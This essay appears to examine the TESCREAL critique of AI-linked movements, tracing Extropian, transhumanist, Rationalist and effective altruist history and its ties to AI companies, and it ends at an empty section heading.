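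Either test can be reasonable, depending on the claim. The looser one suits an argument about money and access, because donors can shape a company whatever they believe, but an argument about what people want needs the stricter one. It is a mistake to use the looser test to decide who belongs and then assume that everyone included holds the strongest beliefs in the bundle. Maréchal (2026), who supports the framework, comes close to this in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, which describes an "AI cult" whose ultimate objective is to automate away human labour and creativity and replace democracy with rule by oligarchs. That may describe some billionaires, but not a Rationalist who gives to malaria charities and worries about AI, even though that person also passes the looser test.

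Nobody seems to know how many people accept the whole bundle. RU Sirius, a writer long associated with transhumanism, made this a main question of his interview with Torres in the magazine Mindplex. Sirius had always found it hard to believe that people took such ideas so seriously. One reader of *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres's reply to sceptics on LessWrong, guessed that fewer than 20% of tech company employees are transhumanists. Even an accurate figure would be weak evidence about the few people who decide what the companies build.

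### A conspiracy theory that leaves out the left

The sociologist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, attacked the acronym from the left. Their essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, came out in June 2023, before the First Monday paper and three days before Torres's Truthdig article. Hughes, himself a longtime advocate of social-democratic transhumanism, runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he founded with Bostrom in 2004. He and Sennesh returned to the subject on the podcast Bungacast, where they set out an alternative to what the programme called "bourgeois futurism".

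Hughes and Sennesh argue that the label merges philosophies with incompatible tenets, works like a conspiracy theory, and erases the left. They begin by conceding that they share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms of the ideologies, and certainly of the rich men who promote them.

The incompatibilities are real, but they are stronger evidence against a common creed than against a common origin. Calvinists and Catholics hold incompatible doctrines but have a common ancestor. Torres uses this point when comparing TESCREAL to a religion that Torres considers big enough for a "clash of eschatologies."

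The conspiracy charge is weak if it means a secret plot, because Gebru and Torres mostly cite published books, public donations and things people have said under their own names. The charge is stronger against their method. Hughes and Sennesh quote the effective altruist blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who argued in *Against TESCREALISM* (2023) that a critic can always put together a set containing the target and "a bunch of bad things." An argument that could discredit anything proves too much, he wrote. Torres can answer that these seven movements, unlike an arbitrary set, have a long record of shared members. But Torres has to show this for each movement separately, and testing only whether someone is "linked" to two of them makes that too easy to skip.

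In the third and most interesting charge, Hughes and Sennesh write that each of the philosophies "has a progressive political wing that has been ignored", and that condemning them wholesale discourages all thinking about humanity's future just when people need to do it. Torres offers something like a reply in the Truthdig article, granting that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views but saying that the most influential figures often champion them. That is a good reason for a critic of power to write about Thiel rather than Hughes, but a historian should still include Hughes, because if transhumanism produced both a social democrat and a libertarian billionaire, it can't alone explain the billionaire's politics.

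### Looking for a cosmist

Oliver Habryka revived LessWrong in 2017 and went on to build Lighthaven, a Berkeley campus where Rationalists and effective altruists hold events. He also runs a project to reform grantmaking. Few people know these networks better. In *The Deep Lore of Lighthaven with Oliver Habryka TBC Episode*, a December 2024 podcast, he said that after ten years in the field he had "never in my life met a Cosmist." Bentham's Bulldog had already complained that he didn't know what about half of the acronym's seven ideologies were, and that neither did most of the effective altruists he knew.

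Habryka's joke doesn't refute the lineage claim, because people can inherit ideas from a movement they have never heard of. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, learned a great deal from the Moravians, a small Protestant church, but plenty of Methodists today couldn't say who the Moravians were. Torres could also point out that cosmist ideas turn up in people who don't use the name, such as Altman, who has written about humans merging with machines. But Altman could have got that idea from many places, so the resemblance doesn't establish a lineage unless somebody shows that the idea came from Goertzel's book. Brennan treats cosmism as a near-synonym of Extropianism.

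Habryka granted that "there's a meaningful thing here" and that he could see why people wanted a word for it, but he objected that critics had made this one to attack and ridicule particular groups. He calls it "the extended rationalist slash effective altruism slash AI safety slash existential risk ecosystem", which he admitted is an extreme mouthful. His name overlaps with the end of the acronym but includes nothing from the first four letters, the transhumanist ones, on which Gebru and Torres base the link to eugenics. Anyone choosing between the names is therefore already taking a side on the history.

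Torres replied to sceptics of the acronym in a newsletter post, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, which opens at an imagined party in Silicon Valley. A guest explains that AI will soon design its own successors, fit a thousand years of science into a day, end poverty and then colonise the universe. Torres notes that other writers describe the same outlook under other names. Adam Becker calls it "the ideology of technological salvation", and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff calls it "The Mindset". Maréchal, who relays this point, has heard from colleagues that the acronym puts them off, and is happy to use different terms.

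Rushkoff is the more useful of these two sources because his book on the subject came out in 2022, before the term TESCREAL was known. He supports Torres's claim that the outlook exists. But "The Mindset" is his name for how some very rich people think, and someone can accept that it exists without accepting that seven movements form one lineage.

### Other strands in the history of AI

Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence at the Australian National University, is the closest to an outsider among these critics. He told Religion News Service in 2026 that TESCREAL "is highly polemical, and ignores many other strands in the history of AI". He added that if it had received little serious intellectual engagement, that was because Gebru and Torres used social media to attack anyone who disagreed with them.

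Torres answered that the framework is relatively new and that people are using it more and more. On the charge of polemic, Torres said that it was "in the eye of the beholder" and that people had good reason to be a bit upset about a movement so dangerous, powerful and often racist. This reply addresses the complaints about tone and reception but not the one about missing strands.

Those strands are easy to find. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. This was essentially the ambition behind AGI, more than thirty years before the Extropians. Fear of intelligent machines also has old roots outside the seven movements. The Truthdig article says that little of what is happening in AI "makes sense outside the TESCREAL framework", and Lazar's objection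 seriously weakens a claim that strong.

The age of the ambition does much less to weaken the narrower claim that the movements helped to start today's leading companies, since a seventy-year-old ambition can still need particular people to raise money for it at a particular moment. Torres can cite direct testimony from Altman, who has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Torres also calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company", and many of its founders and some of its early backers did have ties to effective altruism.

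### Where the two sides part

Brennan and Habryka accept that the groups overlap and that outsiders would find a word for them useful. Gebru and Torres accept that many people in AI have no connection with the bundle. The two sides still disagree about five things.

- How much passed from one movement to the next. Torres says that each arose from the earlier ones and took its shape from them. Brennan's comparisons allow for a common background, but a common background doesn't show that the Extropians, for instance, gave the Rationalists ideas they would otherwise have lacked.
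- Where effective altruism came from. Torres describes it as what happened when Rationalists turned to ethics, in which case it inherited whatever they had inherited. Religion News Service has the two arising "in tandem". If effective altruism instead began among philosophers worried about poverty, transhumanist ideas reached it later and from outside.
- Whether the link to eugenics is real. Some people in these movements defend genetic selection by parents and don't mind the label "liberal eugenics", so with them only the historical half of the claim is in dispute.
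- Whether AI risk concern has other sources. Lazar's point about neglected strands applies here as well, if people outside the movements came to fear AI for their own reasons.
- Whether any of this matters to the argument about AI. Torres thinks the acronym "holds the keys" to understanding both the push for AGI and the backlash against it. Brennan thinks it is no help with the questions people have to answer, such as how likely advanced AI is this century, how dangerous it would be and what treaties it calls for. One post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, turns the method round and traces Gebru and Torres's own rhetoric to twentieth-century Christian disputes about the millennium.

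## From the Extropians to the first AI risk institutes

The best-documented part of the lineage runs through an email list. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of their magazine, Extropy, in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute held conferences, but its mailing list mattered more, and in the mid-1990s many people first met transhumanist ideas there. That is Nick Bostrom's judgement in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), which is partly a memoir, since Bostrom was on the list himself. Among its more thoughtful regulars he names the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden. (It was also on this list that Bostrom posted, in 1996, the racist email he apologised for in 2023.)

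Max More gave the movement five principles, none of them a warning: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. He later replaced spontaneous order, the libertarian principle, with "open society".

People on the Extropians mailing list were arguing with each other about superhuman machines in 1998, two years before Eliezer Yudkowsky had an institute and seven before Bostrom did. That year Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the Singularity, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's idea that superhuman intelligence would soon end the human era. As Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, thirteen replied, Vinge answered, and the discussion then moved to the Extropians list for two weeks in September. Bostrom, More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky all took part. Yudkowsky found his allowance of 1,500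 words too short and wrote *Singularity Analysis*, a separate page answering Bostrom, Hanson, More and Vinge, among others.

The Extropians' mailing list helped to form the views of Yudkowsky, the best-known AI doomer, and of two of his opponents, Hanson and More. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that transhumanists disagreed about whether a sudden Singularity would happen. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky held a long public debate over whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which Hanson doubted. More, the founder, came out against "AI doomerism" in 2023.

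The next organisation, the World Transhumanist Association, inherited people and ideas from the Extropians but tried to shed their politics. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded it in early 1998, partly to make room for transhumanists of all political views and partly to get rid of the cultish atmosphere that some critics had noticed at earlier gatherings. Bostrom wrote its founding *Transhumanist FAQ*, with More and Sandberg among the contributors, and more than fifty people commented on drafts.

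### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky joined the list as a teenager. According to the New Statesman (2025), he had discovered transhumanism in Ed Regis's humorous book of reportage, *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, and the Singularity in Vinge's writing. He told the rest of the story in a series of essays in September 2008, which the website Read the Sequences reprints. He is unusually hard on himself in them. He was also recalling events from six to twelve years earlier, and he admits in one essay that he doesn't trust his memory of his old arguments and finds his old writings too painful to reread. His old posts survive, though, so anyone can check the first half of the story.

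Yudkowsky writes in *My Childhood Death Spiral* that he was already a transhumanist, and at eleven had planned to work on nanotechnology, when he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996. In such an explosion, a machine clever enough to design better machines would set off a runaway process. He writes that he knew at once he would spend his life creating one. The archive supports this account. On 18 November 1996, in a post to the Extropians headed *Sites*, he announced a web page containing an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Ten days later, in *Nanotechnology*, he wrote to somebody who had praised that technology in Fortune magazine. He complained that several Extropians had talked of making contact but none had, because actually doing something was apparently foreign to them.

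*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* sets out an argument he had by 1997 that building a superintelligence must be right. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility makes no difference to any decision. If life does have a meaning, people have failed for thousands of years to find out what it is, so they need something smarter to find it for them. If the probability that life has meaning is *p*, and the gain from building a superintelligence in that case is *G*, the expected gain is *pG* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pG*, which is positive however small *p* is.

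The argument also seemed to answer anyone who feared that a superintelligence would kill everyone. It held that their fear implied either that killing everyone was right, in which case it should happen, or that nothing was right, in which case there was no reason to object. Yudkowsky later saw that he had assumed any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and feel bound to do it. If a machine can be highly intelligent without caring what is right, it could kill people even though their lives matter a great deal. Someone had asked him early on how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, but he took the question for the usual sneer at clever people.

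In April 1999 he started a list of his own for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. He described the Extropians list in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) as "as much as anything, the original parent of this list". He vetted subscribers himself, and the launch notice provided separately for friends of members who weren't already Extropians. His description is about as direct as evidence of descent gets, because he was the founder, wrote it at the time, and wasn't answering a critic.

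In August 1999 a newcomer to the Extropians asked what people meant by surviving the Singularity. Eugene Leitl, another member, answered that the times might become too turbulent for humans to survive. Yudkowsky replied "Untrue" in *Re: Singularity?* (1999). He wrote, meaning to reassure, that given a global computer network, some open-source code for a self-improving AI and a nanotechnology laboratory with poor security, the whole thing would be over before anyone had time to panic.

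At about the same time, Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* as the first complete sketch of how to reach the Singularity. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in Atlanta in July 2000 to build a superintelligent AI. He recalls in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that his strategy until then had been to get any superintelligence at all, by any method that seemed like it might work, and preferably by every method at once.

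*That Tiny Note of Discord* dates Yudkowsky's first doubt to 2000, when it occurred to him that even if life were meaningless, some people might still prefer that an AI not kill them. One of them was Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute. Yudkowsky thought it wrong to take Atkins's money for a project that might do something Atkins would object to, so he began to work out how to write a fallback morality into a machine, though he still thought he would never need it.

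*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) discussed how to design an AI with benevolent goals and how its psychology would differ from a human's. Yudkowsky still saw this as a contingency plan. He gave up the idea of an open-source project using whatever self-modifying code was available, but changed little else, and the institute still planned to start programming as soon as it had enough money. He later regretted changing his mind so gradually, because each small correction let him repair his old plan instead of abandoning it.

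Yudkowsky abandoned it in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he describes looking back at his 1997 proposals and seeing what they would have done if they had worked. He had accepted for years that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but had believed that people would be safe if they reached superintelligence. Now he saw that good intentions, sound scientific practice and being the best available project gave no protection. "In that moment of realization, my childhood technophilia finally broke," he writes. The introduction to the essays on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, dates the final step to 2003, but Yudkowsky dates it to 2002.

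The institute's aim changed with him. It had planned to build a superintelligence quickly, and now it planned to work out how to make one safe before building it. In 2008, Shane Legg objected in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay that anyone trying to solve safety without a concrete design for an AGI would probably miss some important things. He also expected safety to take longer than the first powerful AGI, so a group that put it first was unlikely to win the race. Yudkowsky answered that making the machine do the right thing was the whole design problem, not an extra module. The demand that nobody build superintelligence came in the 2020s, long after the institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

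### Did the fear grow out of the hope?

Torres's account broadly fits Yudkowsky's life well. He wanted superintelligence for years before he feared it, and he started working on making it safe only because he was trying to build it. He also kept most of his earlier hopes. In 2008 he still thought that people should grow more intelligent over time, and that death and old age were the worst things life imposes on them. One of his commenters found a post from December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations working on human enhancement.

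Yudkowsky did, however, give up the belief on which the rest of his programme depended. From 1996 to 2000 he had treated all progress towards superintelligence as purely good, so his whole strategy was speed. Once he thought that the default result was death, he had to abandon that strategy too. Similarly, Arthur Koestler's anti-communism came out of seven years in the Communist Party, and nobody calls it a communist doctrine. The comparison is imperfect because Koestler lost faith in communism's goal as well as its methods, while Yudkowsky still wanted to reach superintelligence.

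Some of the evidence also contradicts the order of events in Torres's account, in which hope comes first and fear develops later. Yudkowsky feared human extinction from the start. One reason for his hurry to build superintelligence in 1997 was that nanotechnological weapons might arrive first and kill everyone. The engineer Eric Drexler had combined hope and fear a decade earlier. In 1986 he published *Engines of Creation*, which described both the great benefits and the dangers of machines that assemble matter atom by atom. That year, two years before the first issue of *Extropy*, he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for the technology and make it safe. Bostrom counts Drexler as a transhumanist, which would keep this history within transhumanism, but even then the fear is as old as the organised movement.

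The August 1999 exchange is also awkward for Torres because Leitl could already imagine people not surviving, while Yudkowsky, who later became a doomer, dismissed the idea. Other people kept raising this fear with Yudkowsky, and he rejected it with a bad argument, so he did not have to invent it once his hopes had matured.

So his case supports the biographical claim that fear grew out of hope. It gives much weaker support to the idea that AI risk concern is a more pessimistic version of the old creed, because he reached the concern by finding an error in that creed.

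### What Bostrom counted as a catastrophe

Bostrom's most influential early text was an academic paper, *Existential Risks* (2002). He presented the material at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. Soon afterwards he posted a "beefed-up version" to the institute's website, in a note headed *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, and wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper. Instead, it came out in March 2002 in the Journal of Evolution and Technology, the World Transhumanist Association's own journal, which had until recently been called the Journal of Transhumanism. Oxford's archive record lists the paper as peer-reviewed and places Bostrom in Yale's philosophy department at the time.

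Bostrom's references and acknowledgements show what he drew on for this paper, one of the founding works on existential risk. Hanson wrote or co-wrote eight of the 104 works he cites. Bostrom thanks Atkins, the Singularity Institute's funder, and the philosopher John Leslie, whose 1996 book on human extinction he calls excellent. He also thanks Bill Joy and Peter Singer for discussions. In a short passage on AI, he writes that people might give the first superintelligence the wrong goal. For example, they might ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it might turn the solar system into a calculator to do so. For further analysis, he refers readers only to the Singularity Institute's 2001 text on Friendly AI, by Yudkowsky.

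His definition of existential risk, with its two halves of annihilation and permanently curtailed potential, doesn't mention transhumanism. The aims come in when he sorts the risks into four kinds:

- *Bangs* are sudden disasters that make Earth-originating intelligent life extinct.
- *Crunches* leave human life going on, but permanently prevent it from developing into posthumanity.
- *Shrieks* bring about some form of posthumanity, but only a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable.
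- *Whimpers* begin with a posthuman civilisation that gradually loses nearly everything we value.

Bostrom uses "posthumanity", a term he takes from the *Transhumanist FAQ*, to mean a society of technologically enhanced beings, with much greater abilities and much longer lives, that we might one day become. Three of his four kinds of existential disaster depend on this idea. Suppose people decided to stay roughly as they are, and then lived in peace and comfort for another million years. If that choice ruled out posthumanity for good, it would be a "crunch", one of those three kinds. His headings under crunches include "technological arrest" and the eugenic worry about "dysgenic" pressures, and he says that a failure to develop technological civilisation would be a crunch. He even considers whether a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would count as a major existential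 risk, since nearly everyone now alive would miss it. He says it would if we define what is desirable by the interests of people now living, but he doesn't settle whether we should define it that way.

So Torres is right that a transhumanist ideal is part of the concept of existential risk. How much this matters for AI depends on which part of the concept the argument relies on. If we remove every reference to posthumanity, the definitions of crunches, shrieks and whimpers no longer work, but the definition of bangs is unchanged, and Bostrom's machine that kills everyone by accident is a bang. He also thought crunches were much less likely than bangs and said crunches should not play a dominant role in our thinking.

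Bostrom's definition of bangs refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than human beings. Read literally, it doesn't cover the case he gives, a superintelligence that kills us, because the superintelligence would itself be intelligent and from Earth. He plainly meant to include that case, but his wording leaves room for successors of some kind, and this is the point Torres criticizes most strongly.

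The paper also shows how hopeful the early worriers still were. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, but he also argued for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and he put superintelligence among those to speed up. He granted that superintelligence had its own dangers, but argued that people would have to face them eventually and that having it early would help with other dangers, especially nanotechnology. Yudkowsky would reach his "Stop" within the year, and at that point the two were recommending different things.

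### Oxford and LessWrong

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the seed grant could pay a few people for three years, and Bostrom needed polymaths willing to work where no method yet existed. One of his earliest hires was Sandberg, a fellow Swede and Extropian. When the institute closed in 2024, Sandberg compiled its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, which he warns is an oral history from the inside, neither complete nor unbiased.

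Hiring someone he knew from a mailing list shows where Bostrom looked for talent, but his 2005 history is better evidence of what the institute would believe. In it, written the year he founded the institute, he calls the effort to understand and reduce existential risks "a central preoccupation for some transhumanists", and names Drexler, Yudkowsky and himself. He also lists three people from outside the movement who had studied threats to human survival: Leslie, the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner.

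The institute also lent its name to Overcoming Bias, a blog about human error that Hanson and Yudkowsky started in 2006. Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of posts there and in 2009 moved them to a new site, LessWrong, which became the home of Rationalism. Everyone involved in this step had been on the Extropians list.

Torres explains Rationalism as a by-product of the plan for utopia, but Yudkowsky says he took up rationality because his cleverness had helped him defend a plan that would have killed everybody. He ends his account of how his earlier thinking collapsed in 2002 by saying that this was when his "training as a rationalist began". On that account, LessWrong is closely descended from singularitarianism, but as a set of precautions against the way its founder had once reasoned. The account may flatter him a little, because a conversion story suits a teacher of rationality, and the essays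 that tell it were part of the material LessWrong was built on.

### Looking for the influence of cosmism

Ben Goertzel's Cosmist manifesto appeared in 2010, too late to have influenced "Existential Risks" or the founding of the Singularity Institute and LessWrong. Whether it influenced later writing on AI risk is an open question.

Modern cosmism is a late branch of transhumanism. Goertzel was active in the World Transhumanist Association, which published his manifesto after renaming itself Humanity+. He had also served as the Singularity Institute's director of research, and if his cosmism had shaped the fears of the people who worried about AI, it would have been through that role. But the documents show him arguing with those people against their concern. In 2008, he commented under Yudkowsky's essay about his own folly that thinking about AGI before trying to build one was nothing unusual,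 and that academics called it theoretical AI research. In October 2010, a few months after the manifesto, he published an essay saying he didn't buy what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds an AGI without first proving it safe will probably end the human race.

One earlier use of the word does involve disaster. In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, later a colleague of Goertzel's in China, called the people who would build godlike machines "Cosmists". He predicted that their conflict with the "Terrans", who would try to stop them, would kill billions. This is a real warning about AI under a cosmist label, but the danger is mostly a war between humans. The book, too, came after the institute was founded and after Bostrom's paper, which cites neither de Garis nor Goertzel.

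Russian cosmism is at least old enough to be an ancestor of AI risk concern. Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that humanity's common task was to use science to raise the dead. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the mathematics of rockets, thought people would settle the cosmos and perfect themselves there. These ideas are strikingly similar to transhumanism, and Goertzel knew the Russians' work and took the name "cosmism" from them. No comparable link has turned up for the people who first wrote about AI risk. Bostrom cites 104 works in the 2002 paper, from Schopenhauer to *Dr. Strangelove*, but none by a Russian cosmist. Tsiolkovsky may have influenced these writers indirectly, through rocketry and science fiction, but he influenced everybody that way. On present evidence, removing cosmism from the acronym would not weaken the rest of the history.

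### Ties to the AI companies

Goertzel influenced the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) more than the fear of it. He popularised the term in the 2000s at the suggestion of Legg, who had once worked for him. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and arms races that Bostrom cites. Legg accepted a prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch for his work on machine superintelligence, and later founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He and Hassabis met Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference the institute ran, and Thiel's fund became one of DeepMind's first backers. The institute wanted AGI built carefully, but it had helped Legg, who had told its leading thinker in 2008 that he would probably lose the race if he put safety first.

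In a 2011 LessWrong interview, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. DeepMind is therefore good evidence for both the race claim and the source claim, or at least for the claim that the same people held both the hope and the fear. Hassabis is harder to place in the genealogy. He had designed video games and taken a doctorate in neuroscience, and had wanted to build thinking machines since he was a boy.

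OpenAI's connection to these earlier groups runs more through reading and conversation than through employment. Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers in August 2014. In early 2015 Altman published two blog posts on the dangers of superhuman machine intelligence, in which he praised the same book and thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI. OpenAI opened that December, and Thiel was among those who pledged money. Altman later said that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI, and these events suggest that the remark was more than a courtesy. But the founders also included Ilya Sutskever and other deep learning researchers who had trained in ordinary university laboratories and who brought the technical ability to do the work.

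Anthropic is the youngest of the three and the furthest from the Extropians. Its early money came from people close to effective altruism. Jaan Tallinn, who had become interested in AI risk by reading Yudkowsky, led the first investment round of $124 million in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz joined it. Bankman-Fried led the second, of $580 million, in 2022. Any influence from the Extropians of the 1990s reached Anthropic through Rationalism and effective altruism, and how much remained depends partly on where effective altruism began.

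All three ties are solid, and they make the race claim hard to dismiss for these companies. They don't show that AGI would have gone unbuilt without them. Thiel's investment made DeepMind possible in 2010, but within a few years Google and Facebook were rapidly buying deep learning talent, and the field no longer needed funders interested in immortality.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism began in 2022 in pseudonymous posts and online conversations. Its best-known advocate, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be the physicist Guillaume Verdon. He and his allies argued from thermodynamics that life, markets and intelligence are all ways matter captures energy and spreads, and that people should help this process instead of trying to steer it.

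The accelerationists of 2022 had much in common with the Extropians of 1990. "Extropy" was a play on entropy, and the Extropian ideas of boundless expansion, dynamic optimism and spontaneous order would also summarize accelerationism. The accelerationists were closer still to the young Yudkowsky, who had thought that all progress towards superintelligence was good and that worrying about its values was a mistake. They were defending roughly this position against critics including Yudkowsky, who had given it up twenty years before.

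But the direct evidence that effective accelerationism descends from the TESCREAL movements is weaker than the resemblance suggests. Half of its name parodies effective altruism, which is enough to show that it is a reaction to part of the bundle. The other half comes from accelerationism, a school of thought associated with the British philosopher Nick Land, who belongs to none of the seven movements. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023, Andreessen lists both Land and Kurzweil among his patron saints, and includes "existential risk" among the ideas he blames for demoralising society. Kurzweil is a real link to singularitarianism. On the whole, effective accelerationism looks like a revolt against the bundle's later movements by people who had picked up some ideas from the earlier ones.

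The table grades each link by the evidence for transmission. A link is "documented" if people, texts or money connect its two ends, "partial" if the connection is real but incomplete or mixed with a break, and "unsupported" if nobody has shown a connection.

| Link | Grade | Best evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians to World Transhumanist Association | Documented | More and Sandberg contributed to Bostrom's founding FAQ | The association set out to escape Extropian politics |
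| Extropians to Singularity Institute | Documented | Yudkowsky called the Extropians list the parent of his own in 1999 | Members disagreed about the Singularity |
| Hope for superintelligence to Yudkowsky's fear of it | Partial | His posts of 1996–1999 and essays of 2008 | He reached the fear by rejecting a central belief |
| Transhumanism to Bostrom's concept of existential risk | Documented | Three of his four categories refer to posthumanity | Extinction counts without it |
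| Extropians to Future of Humanity Institute | Documented | Bostrom and Sandberg had both been on the list | Shared membership doesn't fix what an institute concludes |
| Singularitarianism to Rationalism | Documented | Yudkowsky traces his rationalism to his mistake about AI | The account is his own |
| Modern cosmism to AI risk concern | Unsupported | None found | Goertzel wrote in 2010 and rejected the Singularity Institute's argument |
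| Russian cosmism to AI risk concern | Unsupported | Resemblance only | Bostrom cites no Russian cosmist in 2002 |
| The bundle to DeepMind | Documented | Legg's ties to the Singularity Institute, and Thiel's money | Hassabis had other reasons for wanting AGI |
| The bundle to OpenAI | Documented | Altman's and Musk's debts to Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Much of the technical talent came from elsewhere |
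| Effective altruism to Anthropic | Documented | The first two investment rounds | The link to the Extropians is indirect |
| The bundle to effective accelerationism | Partial | The parody in the name, and Andreessen's debt to Kurzweil | Land's accelerationism is an outside source |

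## Where effective altruism and longtermism came from

Effective altruism supplied much of Anthropic's early money, so how far the company descends from the Extropians depends largely on where effective altruism began. Torres's best-known statement on this, in the Truthdig article, is the hedged claim that "you could see" effective altruism as what happens "when members of the Rationalist community pivot to questions of ethics." A month earlier, in the interview published as Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), Torres had instead begun their introduction to the movement with a paper that the philosopher Peter Singer published in the early 1970s, before Yudkowsky was born.

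If the Truthdig version is right, we would expect the founders of the first effective altruist organisations to have been Rationalists who later took an interest in charity.

### Charity before LessWrong

Peter Singer wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in 1971, while millions of refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter, and published it in 1972. He argues from two main premises, that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning should wade in to save the child, even if it muddies their clothes. Singer then argues that distance makes no moral difference, since an aid agency can reach a child in Bengal on our behalf. If he is right, most people in rich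 countries ought to give away far more than they do. The argument doesn't depend on technology or the far future.

*Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, a hostile essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, traces the movement's indifference to whom it helps, and where, back to this argument.

GiveWell, which ranks charities by how much good a donation does, began in 2007. Its founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, came from the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, according to the *Timeline of effective altruism*. They and some colleagues had been looking for where to donate their own money and found that charities could rarely show what a donation achieved. Yudkowsky and Hanson were already blogging at Overcoming Bias by then, so the dates alone don't rule out an influence. But a comment on *When Did EA Start?* points to an exchange from early 2009 in which Anna Salamon, a colleague of Yudkowsky's,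 explains GiveWell to him, which suggests that his readers hadn't started it.

Giving What We Can asks its members to pledge a tenth of their income. Toby Ord proposed it in 2007 on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, and relaunched it in November 2009 with William MacAskill, then a fellow graduate student. MacAskill has said that he read Singer's paper at eighteen, and *History of effective altruism* says that arguments like Singer's inspired Ord. At first the pledge covered only global poverty.

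Both organisations therefore came from outside the Rationalist community. Ord, however, already had close ties to another part of the bundle.

### The Bostrom connection

By 2022 many journalists described effective altruism as a movement that had recently drifted from buying malaria nets to concerns that sounded like science fiction. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) called longtermism "a growing strain" of the movement. The article reported on Carrick Flynn, who had just lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon on a platform that stressed preparing for pandemics and other disasters.

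The best evidence against that story comes from Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, a study based on four years of reading the movement's forums and 4,836 of its documents. It shows that several people who built effective altruism cared about existential risk from the beginning:

- Ord met Bostrom in 2003, when both had just arrived in Oxford, and has written that Bostrom probably introduced him to existential risk that same day. In 2007, when he thought of Giving What We Can, he was a researcher at Bostrom's institute. Bostrom even helped with its first logo.
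- Jason Matheny showed Ord how public health researchers compare the cost-effectiveness of treatments. By 2006 Matheny was also arguing that reducing existential risk was the cheapest way to save lives.
- Nick Beckstead co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, at Rutgers University in 2010, and was writing about existential risk at the same time. His thesis of 2013, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, became a founding text of longtermism.
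- Pablo Stafforini, later MacAskill's research assistant, had founded the Argentine chapter of the World Transhumanist Association in 2003.

Ord had known Bostrom for six years when LessWrong opened, so transhumanist ideas reached the Oxford founders through a colleague, before Rationalists turned to ethics. Torres is wrong about how the ideas spread, but the link they wanted to show is older than their sentence suggests.

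Gleiberman goes further and argues that the movement talked about poverty to the public and newcomers, but about AI and existential risk among its core members, and that it used the first to recruit for the second. Some of the evidence is hard to explain away. Jonas Vollmer, who helped run a fundraising group called Raising for Effective Giving, wrote in 2018 that the group prioritised the long-term future but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". In 2012 MacAskill noted with approval that new members tended to arrive worried about poverty or animals and were often persuaded to focus on existential risk. Ten years later he told the public that the thought of helping unknown future people had not moved him at first.

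MacAskill could have meant both things, because someone can list a cause as worth considering long before it moves him. Poverty was also more than a way to recruit people. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder (now called Coefficient Giving), gave most of its money to global health in the years after 2012, according to figures in *EA is more than longtermism*, with AI a closer second from 2021. Gleiberman's documents establish that AI risk was there early and that leaders played it down in public, but they are weaker evidence that leaders thought poverty unimportant.

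### How the groups joined

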